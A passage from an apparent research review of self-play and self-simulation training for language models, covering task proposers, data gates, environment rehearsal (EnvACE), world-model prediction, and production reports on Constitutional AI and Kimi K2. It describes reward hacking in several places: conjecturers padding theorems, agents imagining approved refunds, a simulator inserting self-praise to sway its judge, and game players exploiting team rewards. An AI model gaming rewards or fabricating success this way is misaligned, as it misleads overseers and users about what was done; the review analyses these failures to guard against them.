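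The twin language excludes such ambiguous programs. Without the gate, solvers trained on it stayed near the untrained model's accuracy when rewarded for true outputs, but fell well below that accuracy when rewarded for agreement. Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability and that no reward is enough without one. The second conclusion holds for Python but not for the twin language, whose own rules serve the gate's purpose. The gains on the twin are less certain than the losses, because a test of 150 problems has a standard error of about 0.04.

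### Why access to true answers sped up the collapse

When the gate was off and the solver was rewarded for agreement among its answers, training on coding collapsed faster if the proposer's reward used true outputs. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They argue that a proposer rewarded this way writes clear, well-formed programs, on which the solver's answers converge most easily. Because the solver is not rewarded for correct answers, clearer tasks only help it reach a consensus sooner.

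Another possible reason is the proposer's reward formula. A proposer with access to true outputs earns most when the solver is wrong, and the solver earns most when its answers agree, so both rewards are highest when all the answers are the same and wrong. The true outputs help the proposer find tasks that produce such errors, and the solver gets no reward for correcting them.

The paradox concerns speed, since both coding runs ended near zero. On the twin, the run that used true outputs in the proposer's reward finished at 0.38, and the run that used claimed outputs finished at 0.18, so access to true outputs may have limited the damage there. A difference in speed between two coding runs is also weak evidence for a general rule.

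### When the gate leaks

Pu and colleagues also let the gate admit a share $\varepsilon$ of the tasks it would normally reject, in runs where neither role's reward used true outputs. At $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the difference between the agreement reward and true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on separate test problems barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was 0.651 at $\varepsilon = 20\%$ but 0.004 at $\varepsilon = 40\%$.

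An average over several kinds of test hid this collapse. At a 40% leak, the average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, and it fell below that value only at a 70% leak.

A leak of 20% does not mean that 20% of the training pool is bad. If a share $b$ of proposals is invalid, the invalid share of newly admitted tasks is

$$\frac{\varepsilon b}{\varepsilon b + 1 - b}.$$

If the gate admits 20% of invalid tasks and 40% of proposals are invalid, 12% of admitted tasks are invalid. If the proposer gets worse and 90% of its proposals are invalid, that share rises to 64%, even though the gate has not changed. Training on invalid tasks can make the proposer worse, which may explain why accuracy fell so abruptly.

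The exact thresholds are uncertain. In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. By step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 when the gate stayed strict throughout. Yet a 5% leak from the first step had done almost no harm. Pu and colleagues do not explain the difference, which may reflect variation between runs.

A strict gate did not keep the model improving indefinitely either. In the run with true outputs in both rewards, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, more slowly while it reused stored tasks, and hardly at all after step 440. In the run with claimed outputs and agreement, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool late in training. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside.

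### The learnable-information argument

A gate can keep bad tasks out, but it cannot make the remaining tasks useful. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that self-play stalls when new tasks contain too little that the model can learn. They use epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues' measure of the structure that a learner with limited computation can extract. Among all models $P$ within a given limit on size and computation, the best description of data $X$ minimises

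$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

The first term is the length of the model's own description, which for the best model equals the learnable information. The second measures what the model still cannot predict. Both terms are small for a page of ones, while a page of coin tosses is unpredictable but contains nothing to learn. Useful tasks lie between these extremes, and the set of useful tasks changes as the model improves.

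Liu and colleagues set three requirements for a system that keeps improving:

- **The roles must differ in difficulty and improve together.** Setting a factoring problem, for example, is easier than solving it. As the solver improves, the proposer and the role that checks answers must improve too.
- **The model's capacity must grow.** It needs more parameters or longer reasoning to absorb richer data.
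- **The system must seek outside information.** It should choose new documents or other sources according to what the solver currently gets wrong, because a fixed collection eventually runs out.

Even when the proposer and solver share weights, an update that makes the model better at solving tasks may not make it better at choosing them.

The estimate of learnable information is a model's total prediction error while it first reads the data, minus the trained model's total error on the same data. If the totals are 900 and 600 bits, the estimate is 300 bits. Stronger proposers wrote data with more learnable information, and induction tasks contained more than the other two task types. Larger solvers extracted more up to a point and then less, perhaps because they began to memorise. In a self-play loop like Absolute Zero's, the estimate fluctuated widely from round to round instead of rising.

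These results are consistent with the argument but do not test the remedy, because no experiment compared a system that met the three requirements with one that did not. Liu and colleagues also require learnable information to increase every round, which seems stronger than necessary because a model that learned the same amount of useful new material each round would also keep improving. They acknowledge that the measure is new and that some of the structure it counts may not help with the intended task.

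### Search as a source of new material

*Search Self-play*, by Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025), trains one language model as both proposer and solver, and lets it search for outside facts in both roles. The proposer receives a known answer, such as a person's name, searches Wikipedia for related facts, and writes a question with that answer. The solver then runs its own searches to find the answer. The proposer receives a higher reward when the solver fails.

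A proposer could exploit this reward by writing questions that do not lead to the stated answer. The data gate therefore gives the solver the documents the proposer found and has it answer without searching. Training uses the question only if this answer is right.

The proposer can exploit this check as well. Given five biographies, it might write the question "Who was born earliest?", which has a clear answer among those five people but not among everyone on Wikipedia. Adding four unrelated documents to the check makes such questions riskier for the proposer, because one of them may describe someone born earlier.

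| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | General questions | Questions needing several facts |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 49.5% | 36.7% |
| Check with the proposer's documents only | 58.5% | 38.2% |
| Check with four unrelated documents added | 60.0% | 41.6% |

Training the proposer mattered more here than in Absolute Zero. Average accuracy across seven tests rose from 41.5% to 49.5% when both roles were trained, but only to 44.2% when the solver alone was trained. In the solver-only run, the solver soon answered about 90% of the fixed proposer's questions correctly, and its accuracy on separate tests later declined. The base version of the model improved from 22.3% to 48.7%. Since that is close to the instruction-tuned version's 49.5%, much of the base version's larger gain may have come from learning to follow instructions and use the search tool.

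The method uses a good deal of outside information, although Lu and colleagues describe it as working without supervision. The answers come from public training sets, the facts come from Wikipedia, and a language model judges whether the solver's answer matches the known one.

### Tasks that only look different

New questions do not help much if they all require the same method. "How many chickens and rabbits have 35 heads and 94 legs?" is solved the same way as a puzzle about cars and motorcycles with a given number of wheels. Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *R-Diverse*, which improves on an earlier system, R-Zero. Both systems train a separate challenger and solver from the same base model, so the two roles do not share weights after training starts. The training answers come from majority votes.

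R-Zero penalises the challenger for writing similarly worded questions within a batch. That penalty fell during training, but the questions increasingly repeated those of earlier rounds and required the same skills. R-Diverse therefore compares questions by how they are solved. A separate coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, translates each question into a Python program with neutral variable names, and another network turns the program into a list of numbers. The challenger loses reward if these numbers are close to those of other new questions or of questions stored from earlier rounds. The solver also practises on some of the stored questions.

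R-Diverse raised the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 42.6 to 50.7 after three rounds and 52.6 after five. R-Zero reached 49.1 after three rounds, then declined. With the 8-billion-parameter model, R-Diverse reached 56.5 after five rounds, and R-Zero reached 54.7.

This supports Wilson and colleagues' advice to use varied questions when the reward is a majority vote. But the solver trains for only 75 steps over five rounds, too few to test Shafayat and colleagues' concern about collapse after hundreds of steps. Unlike the Python programs in Absolute Zero, the programs here measure similarity and do not check the answers, so a wrong majority answer can still become a training label.

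### Theorem proving with a guide

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) instead tied each new task to a fixed goal of proving 3,323 theorems in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks proofs. For each unproved theorem, a conjecturer writes a simpler related one for the solver to practise on, and a guide scores the new theorem for relevance and clarity. All three roles start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B but do not share weights afterwards, and the guide stays frozen during self-play.

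The conjecturer's reward is the guide's score multiplied by a difficulty reward. The difficulty reward is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. Otherwise, it is 1 minus the solver's success rate. The conjecturer therefore gets a high reward only for theorems that are hard, provable and relevant.

Based on a fitted curve, the share of theorems the system eventually proves would be 7% higher than with the best ordinary reinforcement learning. The system also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary training never proved, though with about twice as many attempts. After 6.3 million attempts, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each theorem. The comparison is uneven because the smaller model's total, including practice, works out to about 1,900 attempts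 per theorem.

Without the guide, the conjecturer exploited the difficulty reward. More than 80% of its theorems ended up with conclusions of the form "A or B", compared with under 10% of the target theorems, and the conclusions became nearly ten times as long. The solver had more usable practice theorems but proved fewer targets. The estimated eventual success rate was 65.5% without the guide and 67.1% with it. This difference is only slightly larger than the 1.1% variation that Bailey and colleagues found when they refitted the curve, although the system with the guide also led throughout training.

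Giving the conjecturer target theorems mattered more than using the guide. Without either, self-play did no better than ordinary training. A frozen conjecturer helped at first, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the conjecturer wrote.

The solver's training method can also stop the conjecturer from learning. Under one common method, the solver's answers became nearly identical across attempts, so it proved each theorem either every time or never. The conjecturer gets no reward in either case. Absolute Zero's proposer reward has the same weakness.

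The Lean compiler checked every proof exactly, and the target theorems came from existing mathematics problems. Bailey and colleagues also read the theorems from a long test run and revised the guide's prompt to penalise the faults they found. They then trained the guide on 2,048 examples written with GPT-4.1 mini to teach it the right format.

In theory, self-play with an exact checker can improve a model greatly without new documents. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) treat theorems as points in a network and link two theorems if every possible prover has nearly the same success rate on both. If every finite set of theorems has enough links to theorems outside it, and a prover trained on some theorems can prove most others of the same kind, the number of theorems it can prove grows exponentially with the number of self-play rounds.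 Nobody has shown that real theorems and language models meet these conditions.

The new theorems could also be trivial variations, such as ever longer sums. Chen and Li therefore propose measuring diversity by counting how many theorems lie within a few links of those the prover already knows. If two provers know the same number of theorems, the one whose theorems are spread across several areas can reach more new ones.

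### Writing whole environments as code

A proposer can also write a complete environment. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) have one model write a Python program that sets the starting situation, responds to each action and calculates the reward. The same model then acts in that environment, and training in both roles updates the same weights.

The model also writes a hint for each environment. The proposer's reward is the agent's average result with the hint minus its average result without it. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time with the hint and 30% without, the reward is 0.5. Trivial and impossible environments give no reward, because the hint makes no difference. However, the formula alone would also reward an environment that requires an arbitrary password given only in the hint, even though the agent would learn nothing from it.

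With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE averaged 5.3 points more than the best method with fixed environments across eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning. The environments used material from documents in a large pretraining collection, and Python ran the code. But the model wrote the reward rules, so running them exactly in Python did not show whether they rewarded the right behaviour.

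## Training experiments in which the model plays the environment's responses

SPADE's model wrote each environment as a program, so Python code determined what each action did. A model can also write every response itself, without a program, as in the opening calendar example. Its responses may then contradict one another or differ from those of a real tool.

### Search inside the model

Language models played this double role before anyone trained them for it. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, used LLaMA-33B with two prompts. Under one prompt, the model proposed the next step towards a goal. Under the other, it predicted the situation after that step. Their method, Reasoning via Planning, looks for a good plan with Monte Carlo tree search, which repeats four operations:

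1. Follow promising steps through the part of the tree explored so far.
2. At the end of that path, propose several new steps and predict the result of each.
3. Continue from one of them, again with predicted results, until the plan reaches the goal or a length limit.
4. Use the rewards along the path to update the estimated value of every step on it.

To choose a path, the search picks the action with the largest value of

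$$Q(s,a) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $Q$ is the estimated value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, $N(s)$ counts visits to the situation, $N(s,a)$ counts how often the search has tried the action there, and $w$ sets the size of the bonus for rarely tried actions. Suppose $w = 1$ and the search has visited a situation nine times. An action with a value of 0.6 and eight tries gets 1.12, while an action with a value of 0.5 and one try gets 1.98, so the search tries the second one again.

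One test was Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order. The reward combined the probability the model assigned to a move with the number of goal conditions that the predicted arrangement satisfied. The method solved an average of 64% of the problems that needed two, four or six moves. The same model solved almost none when it only reasoned step by step.

The model's weights did not change. The search could not check its predictions against real blocks, so a wrong prediction could make a useless move look like progress. Because the search keeps the plans with the best predicted results, it tends to keep plans based on such errors.

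### How EnvACE trains both roles

EnvACE makes the predicted responses part of training. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a pair of headphones. Each rollout goes as follows:

1. Under the acting prompt, the model writes a call to the refund tool.
2. Under the rehearsal prompt, the same weights write the tool's response.
3. A program adds the call and the response to the history, and the acting role reads both before its next action.
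4. The two roles alternate until the final answer or a limit of 30 turns.
5. An outside judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, decides how well the rollout did, and the resulting reward trains the outputs of both roles.

Under the published rehearsal prompt, the model must first check that the call has the right format, names an available tool and supplies valid arguments. If the call fails any of these checks, the model must return an error message. If it passes, the model looks for a similar call among the recorded examples in the prompt and reuses that call's result. It invents a response only if it finds no similar call.

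The update compares each output's reward with the average for its own role. For an output of role $r$ in rollout $i$ of task $x$, the advantage is

$$A = R_i - \mu_{x,r},$$

where $R_i$ is the reward for the rollout and $\mu_{x,r}$ is the average reward over all outputs of that role on that task. Suppose one rollout succeeds after a single tool call and another fails after four. Only one of the five rehearsed responses belongs to the successful rollout, so the rehearsal average is 0.2. The acting role also writes a final answer each time, so two of its seven outputs belong to the success, and its average is 0.29. The successful response gets an advantage of 0.8, and each successful action gets 0.71. A single average for both roles would ignore this difference.

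No real tool runs during training, so outside information has to come from the data and the judge. The data come from *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), which began with 310,000 dialogues written by a language model, so even the recorded tool responses are a model's text. GPT-5 helped filter the dialogues and wrote a checklist for each turn of the remaining ones. In one dialogue, the payments on a van exceed the user's $500 target, and one checklist item requires the assistant to suggest a cheaper option.

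Zhang and colleagues used these checklists with a separate model that simulated the tools and judged the results. Reinforcement learning then raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 18.6% to 26.8% on τ²-Bench, a test of customer service with tools and a simulated customer. An agent can evidently learn useful behaviour from simulated tools, whether or not it simulates them itself.

### What the comparisons show

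Xu and colleagues tested whether it helps to have the agent write the environment's responses. They trained Qwen3-8B in three ways and averaged each τ²-Bench score over four runs.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Score on τ²-Bench |
|---|---|
| None | 30.0% |
| Standard GRPO | 31.2% |
| Acting and rehearsing, with separate weights | 35.5% |
| Acting and rehearsing, with shared weights | 36.7% |

EnvACE scores 5.5 points higher than standard GRPO, and shared weights account for 1.2 of those points. This is weak evidence that rehearsal teaches the acting role how tools behave, especially since the paper reports no measure of spread for the scores. The other 4.3 points are also hard to interpret because the paper does not specify what supplied the tool responses for standard GRPO. If they came from a different simulator, the gain might reflect that simulator's quality.

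The results at other sizes are uneven. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests tool calls, and its multi-turn part requires the agent to act on earlier responses.

| Model | τ²-Bench, untrained | τ²-Bench, EnvACE | BFCL multi-turn, untrained | BFCL multi-turn, EnvACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.4% | 15.3% | 15.8% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.9% | 28.5% | 37.3% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.0% | 36.7% | 42.1% | 45.3% |

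Only the largest model improved on both tests. Rehearsal may require a model that can already imitate a tool fairly well, but three model sizes are too few to establish this. Nobody has tried EnvACE on a model with more than 8 billion parameters.

EnvACE's 8-billion-parameter model averaged 32.9% on three sets of tests, the highest among the compared methods for training tool-using agents. The next best model of its size, trained in environments written as programs, averaged 31.9%. EnvACE did not lead on every test. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, fine-tuned a model on dialogues that larger models had simulated from start to finish. That model scored 38.5% on τ²-Bench but 19.8% on BFCL as a whole, where Qwen3-8B without further training scored 44.0%.

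Li and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, with OpenAI's o4-mini as both the simulator and the judge. Fine-tuning on simulated dialogues had raised Qwen3-8B's score on two parts of τ²-Bench from 23.8% to 49.3%, and reinforcement learning added 1.7 points. Training the agent cannot change o4-mini, whereas EnvACE's simulator changes with every update.

### An incentive to imagine success

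Suppose the assistant requests the headphone refund in all four rollouts of a group. In two of them, the simulated tool returns "approved" and the assistant tells the customer that the money is on its way. In the other two, the tool returns "refused" and the assistant apologises. The judge gives a score of 1 to the rollouts with completed refunds and 0 to the others.

The average reward is 0.5, so each "approved" gets an advantage of $+0.5$ and each "refused" gets $-0.5$. The four refund calls are identical and their advantages cancel out, so the update leaves the probability of requesting a refund roughly unchanged but makes the tool more likely to approve one. It also makes the apology less likely, although apologizing may be the right reply to a real refusal.

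To see how this differs from learning to predict the tool, let $p = 1/(1+e^{-\phi})$ be the probability that the model writes "approved", where $\phi$ is a parameter that training can change. Let $u$ be the probability that the real tool approves. The two gradients are

$$\underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{for expected reward}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{u-p}_{\text{for predicting real responses}}.$$

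If the real tool approves 10% of such requests and $p$ is 50%, the first gradient is $+0.25$ and the second is $-0.40$. Training on reward moves the model away from the real tool's behavior, and the gradient for reward does not depend on $u$. That gradient is the environment term from the first section, applied to a single word.

The checklist can reverse the incentive. If the recorded dialogue ended in a refusal, GPT-5 may have written an item that requires the assistant to explain the refusal. Rollouts with "refused" would then earn the reward, so the update would favour the recorded outcome. The model can also copy a recorded response if the rehearsal prompt contains one. Both safeguards are weaker when the agent makes a call that was not in the original dialogue, which is when a simulator is most needed.

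Xu and colleagues report task success but do not measure how often rehearsed responses match those of real tools. They warn that a rehearsed response is a prediction and that consequential uses still need real execution and checking. A direct test would send the same calls to a working tool and to the model before and after training, then compare how often each reported success. τ²-Bench uses its own tools to respond, so the gain there suggests that any drift in the rehearsed responses was not severe enough to ruin the model's performance as an agent, but it does not show that those responses became more accurate.

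### Rehearsal before a real action

EnvACE can also rehearse after training. The model works through the whole task with imagined responses, evaluates the attempt and suggests improvements. After several attempts, it condenses them into a short recommendation, which it reads before carrying out the task once with the real tools. The attempts can be independent, or each can build on the one before.

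In one example, a customer wanted to change a flight on a basic economy ticket, which the airline's rules did not allow. The model rehearsed the change, then looked up the reservation instead of making it. Two models that did not rehearse tried to make the change and failed the task.

Xu and colleagues kept the acting model the same and varied which model wrote the imagined responses. They ran each variant only once because the experiment was expensive.

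| Rehearsal before the real attempt | τ²-Bench | BFCL multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | 41.9% |
| Two independent attempts, responses by untrained Qwen3-8B | 32.2% | 41.4% |
| Two independent attempts, responses by EnvACE | 38.0% | 43.9% |
| Two successive attempts, responses by untrained Qwen3-8B | 31.0% | 38.8% |
| Two successive attempts, responses by EnvACE | 34.8% | 42.3% |

The trained model's responses were more useful in all four comparisons, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain. This is the paper's best evidence, though indirect, that training improved the simulator. Successive attempts did worse than independent ones, perhaps because an error in the first imagined attempt caused errors in the second.

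More attempts helped further. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, the score with independent attempts rose from 42.1% with one attempt to 49.5% with five.

Much of the 6.6-point gain from two attempts may only make up for the more random sampling used in the table, so the gain may be smaller in practice. In the main experiments, which sampled words less randomly, the same trained model scored 36.7% on τ²-Bench without any rehearsal. The best score in the table is only 1.3 points higher.

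### Rewarding predictions that come true

A model can predict the environment's responses while a real environment still supplies them. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Agent*, had one model predict what it would observe after each action and then compared the prediction with the actual observation. The comparison measures how much of the text matches, on a scale from 0 to 1. For an action with task reward $R_{\text{task}}$ and prediction score $R_{\text{pred}}$, the combined reward is

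$$R = R_{\text{task}}\,(1 + R_{\text{pred}}).$$

If an action contributes to success and the task reward is 1, it earns 1.8 when the prediction scores 0.8 and 1.2 when the prediction scores 0.2. If the rollout fails and the task reward is zero, even a perfect prediction earns nothing. In the refund example, a model that predicts "approved" gains nothing when the real tool returns a refusal, and the rollout continues from that refusal.

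An agent could still exploit this reward by repeating harmless actions whose results it already knows, because among successful rollouts the reward favours actions with predictable results. Predicting further ahead also lowered performance. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, success on ALFWorld's household tasks fell from 90.9% to 75.6% when the prediction horizon rose from 5% to 20% of the maximum number of steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that long predictions crowd the prompt and encourage guessing and reward hacking.

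The model also acts as the environment by choosing which tasks to practise. It reads each failed rollout and names the kind of mistake, such as taking the wrong apple from a fridge. It then searches a record of earlier failures for tasks that went wrong in a similar way, and a program returns those tasks to the training set. Unlike a proposer, the model selects existing tasks instead of writing new ones. A wrong diagnosis wastes some practice, but it cannot cause a failed rollout to be counted as a success.

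The table compares Role-Agent with ordinary GRPO and with GiGPO, a variant that also compares actions taken from the same state. Role-Agent builds on GiGPO.

| Model and method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GiGPO | 86.7% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Role-Agent | 90.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GiGPO | 90.8% | 72.8% |
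| Qwen2.5-7B, Role-Agent | 93.8% | 77.1% |

The comparison with GiGPO isolates the effect of the two environment roles, which added 3.0 to 6.9 points. Both roles contributed, since the smaller model's success on WebShop fell from 71.9% to 68.3% without the prediction reward and to 66.9% without the task selection.

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) separates training on prediction from training on the task. The model first acts in a real environment to collect observations. It then learns to predict them, with a reward of 1 when the prediction is close enough in meaning to the real observation and 0 otherwise. A separate network measures closeness by turning both texts into lists of numbers. The model trains on task success only after this stage.

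Prediction training alone raised success on ALFWorld from 13.0% to 32.6%, even though no reward depended on completing a task. Adding it before ordinary reinforcement learning raised the final result from 81.0% to 87.9% on ALFWorld and from 38.0% to 43.7% on τ²-Bench. These results, averaged over three runs, support EnvACE's central idea that learning to play the environment can improve how the model acts. However, the model was trained to predict real observations, so the results do not show that invented responses would work as well.

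### What the shared weights store

*How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) suggests how the two skills can help each other without interfering much. Xu, Yu and colleagues repeated this two-stage training and compared the weight changes from each stage. A change to a layer's weights has input directions, which determine the features it responds to, and output directions, which determine how it alters the layer's output.

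Removing the prediction stage's 500 leading output directions from the later policy update did not lower success on familiar ALFWorld tasks. The success rate was 91.7%, compared with 87.0% for the intact model. Keeping only those output directions lowered it to 60.4%, whereas keeping only the 500 input directions that mattered most for prediction preserved a rate of 83.6%. The two stages therefore seem to respond to similar features of a situation but use them to change different outputs.

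This bears on the earlier worry that training one role moves the other. For two simple weight changes $uv^\top$ and $u'v'^\top$, where $u$ and $u'$ are output directions and $v$ and $v'$ are input directions, the overlap is

$$(u \cdot u')(v \cdot v').$$

If the output directions are nearly at right angles, the overlap is small even when the input directions coincide. Training the acting role might then disturb the environment role less than the toy example with one shared parameter suggested. However, the measurements come from models that learned from real observations. In EnvACE, task reward also trains the rehearsed responses directly, which could disturb the environment role even if the overlap is small.

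### Praise inside a prediction

Training on real observations does not prevent reward hacking if a language model scores the predictions. The separate simulator in *Qwen-AgentWorld* trained on records from real terminals, websites, phones and other environments, but it still learned to praise its own predictions. Its judge scored five qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency, from 1 to 5. The simulator added statements such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and repeated key terms from the judge's instructions.

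The developers added a rule-based check. They also had the judge identify content with only one correct value and require an exact match for it. A program removed the simulator's reasoning before the judge saw the prediction. The developers also tried a simpler reward, in which the judge decided whether a response could have come from a real environment. Training with this reward made almost no progress, because the judge could reject predictions identical to the real response.

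When one model plays both agent and environment, both the judge and the agent would read praise of this kind. After reading that the operation succeeded, the agent might stop checking its work. EnvACE's rehearsal prompt forbids commentary, but an ordinary tool response can include a field that reads "status: success".

### Plans that work only in the simulator

Even an honest simulator can mislead an agent that uses it to choose between plans. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets at the same time. Language models separate from the agent predicted the next board, and a program that applies the rules computed what would really happen.

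The main difficulty was predicting what the other players would do. A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B predicted the whole board correctly 65.1% of the time when it received everyone's orders, but only 20.8% of the time when it received just the agent's. Larger models and longer histories did not close the gap.

Errors also accumulated from step to step. Ni and colleagues scored how well the predicted armies and fleets matched the real ones, with 100 as a perfect score. Given only the agent's orders, Qwen3-8B scored 86.5 at the fifth step if it received the true board before each prediction, and 55.4 if it had to build on its own predictions. A rehearsed dialogue also builds on the model's own predictions, since each invented response becomes part of the history for the next.

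When the models had only the agent's orders, plans tended to succeed more often in the models than in the real game. When the agent used a model to choose among several candidate moves, the predicted gain grew with the number of candidates, but the real gain hardly changed. Choosing the highest estimate favours moves that the model overestimates, even if its errors average zero. Suppose ten moves are equally good, and the model's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one supply centre, the territory that players compete for. The highest estimate will be too high by about 1.5 centres on average, compared with about 0.6 for two moves.

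Imagined games could still be useful for training. A small model learned to imitate the agent's orders from successful games, played either in the real game or in a simulator. Success means finishing ten phases with at least as many supply centres as at the start.

| Games used for training | Success against six fixed opponents |
|---|---|
| 1,000 real | 47.5% |
| 1,000 imagined | 43.0% |
| 1,000 real and 1,000 imagined | 53.5% |
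| 2,000 real | 54.0% |
| 2,000 imagined | 47.5% |

Adding imagined games to real ones helped almost as much as adding more real games, but imagined games alone were worse. Starting from a model already trained to predict the board helped more. With 1,000 real games, first training the model on 320,000 recorded board changes raised success from 47.5% to 59.5%.

Diplomacy is hard to simulate because opponents have intentions that the agent cannot see. Customers are similar in this respect. A calendar is easier to simulate. It usually changes only when the agent changes it, so most of its responses follow from the records and the rules.

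### One model for every speaker

A model can also play those other people and learn from their side of the exchange. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, trained one model to take every part in a conversation. Each participant has a separate prompt with a character and a goal, and the others' remarks form its environment. If $c^t$ is the conversation up to turn $t$ and $p_i$ is the description of participant $i$, the next remark is

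$$y_i^t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c^t, p_i).$$

All participants speak at once, and a program adds their remarks to the shared conversation. Each participant receives its own reward at the end. GRPO is unsuitable because the participants influence one another and pursue different goals, so their remarks are not separate attempts at one task. Jiang and colleagues instead use PPO, first working out how much credit each turn deserves and then dividing it among the words in that turn.

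In one set of training conversations, GPT-5 scored each speaker on criteria such as reaching its goal and maintaining the relationship. For example, a seller who wants $2.00 a pound for apples and a buyer who wants to pay $1.50 might settle on $1.80 for a bulk order. Since one model plays both people, it could raise both scores by making each of them unusually agreeable. The test partly rules this out, because the trained Qwen2.5-7B talked to an untrained copy and still scored higher than its partner on the reported criteria. However, another GPT-5 model gave the test scores, so they may favor the same behavior as the training scores.

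In Werewolf, a game of hidden identities, the werewolves try to avoid discovery while the villagers vote to eliminate them. The reward is more reliable here because the rules determine which team wins. One team's gain is the other's loss, so the model cannot raise both teams' rewards by writing obliging responses. This removes the specific incentive in the refund example. After training, the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%.

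A game that always has a winner creates a different problem, because one team is rewarded however badly everyone plays. The models repeated the game's instructions or mixed languages, and still received credit if their side won. Jiang and colleagues therefore began with examples from human experts and had GPT-5 inspect every remark during training. A remark that failed earned no credit for its turn, even if the team won. They also stopped training when too many remarks failed. Without these measures, reward hacking was severe and training produced little of value.

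## Reports from production models and working systems

Most of the experiments so far used research models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Developers of much larger models also have those models revise and judge their own work, and some have published their methods. They usually include a signal from outside the model somewhere in training, though often not in the reward itself.

### Constitutional AI

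Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, had two stages. In the first, an assistant received a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wi-fi. After answering, it criticised its answer using one of 16 written principles, then rewrote it. Anthropic then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a language model chose the one that better fitted a principle people had supplied. Anthropic trained a preference model on about 183,000 of these choices and about 135,000 human choices about which answers were more helpful. The preference model's scores were the reward for reinforcement learning. The author and critic shared weights in the first stage, but a separate network gave the reward in the second.

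Anthropic also found that written critiques improved the revisions of smaller models but made little difference for larger ones, according to a preference model's scores. With too much reinforcement learning, the model began adding stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers. When the judge reasoned before choosing, it usually assigned its choice a probability close to 100%. Anthropic got better results by limiting the judge's probabilities to between 40% and 60%, so that confident mistakes had less effect.

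In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution and said that Claude uses it to write training conversations and rank possible responses, which can help train later versions of Claude. The judge is then an earlier model that stays fixed while the later one trains. Anthropic did not say how much of the training signal comes from these rankings.

### Kimi's critic

Kimi K2, a model with over a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot, learned from two kinds of reward, according to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). For tasks such as mathematics and programming, a program checked K2's answers, for example by running tests. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 wrote several responses, and the reward came from a K2 critic that compared them in pairs.

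The critic used a general rubric, rubrics that people had written for particular tasks, and rules against reward hacking, which forbid praising the user's question at the start of a response or explaining why the response is good. Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may favour confident answers even when the question is uncertain.

Moonshot first trained the critic on preference data, then, during reinforcement learning, kept updating it on K2's attempts at verifiable tasks. If K2 writes eight solutions to a geometry problem and a program finds that three are right, the critic can learn to rank those three above the others. Moonshot expects the improvement to carry over to tasks that no program can check.

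Rentschler and Roberts found that known answers for 10% of problems kept a self-judging model stable, but those problems were the same kind as the rest. Kimi's critic has to transfer what it learns from mathematics to fiction, and it might get better at spotting a faulty calculation while still overrating a dull story. Moonshot credits the method with improvements in creative writing but does not report a separate test of this transfer.

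It is also unclear whether the actor and critic share weights. Moonshot calls both K2 and says the model judges its own outputs, but also describes updates to "the critic model". The two could be one network with two prompts or two copies of the same network.

Moonshot also used simulated environments to prepare K2 for reinforcement learning. Language models played the users, and a simulator answered calls to more than 20,000 invented tools and over 3,000 real ones. The simulator stored the environment's state, so a change made by one call persisted to the next, unlike in the rehearsed calendar in the first section. A language-model judge kept only the successful runs, and K2 learned to imitate them. That selection may favour runs in which the simulator happened to return favourable results. For coding tasks, Moonshot added sandboxes, isolated computers that run real code.

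In the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), Moonshot describes wider use of language-model judges, which now score coding and search agents as well as conversations. Their scores supplement verified rewards. For example, a program can check whether a web page works, while the judge assesses how it looks. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics so that the model cannot succeed by exploiting just one. It does not say whether these judges share weights with the model they score.

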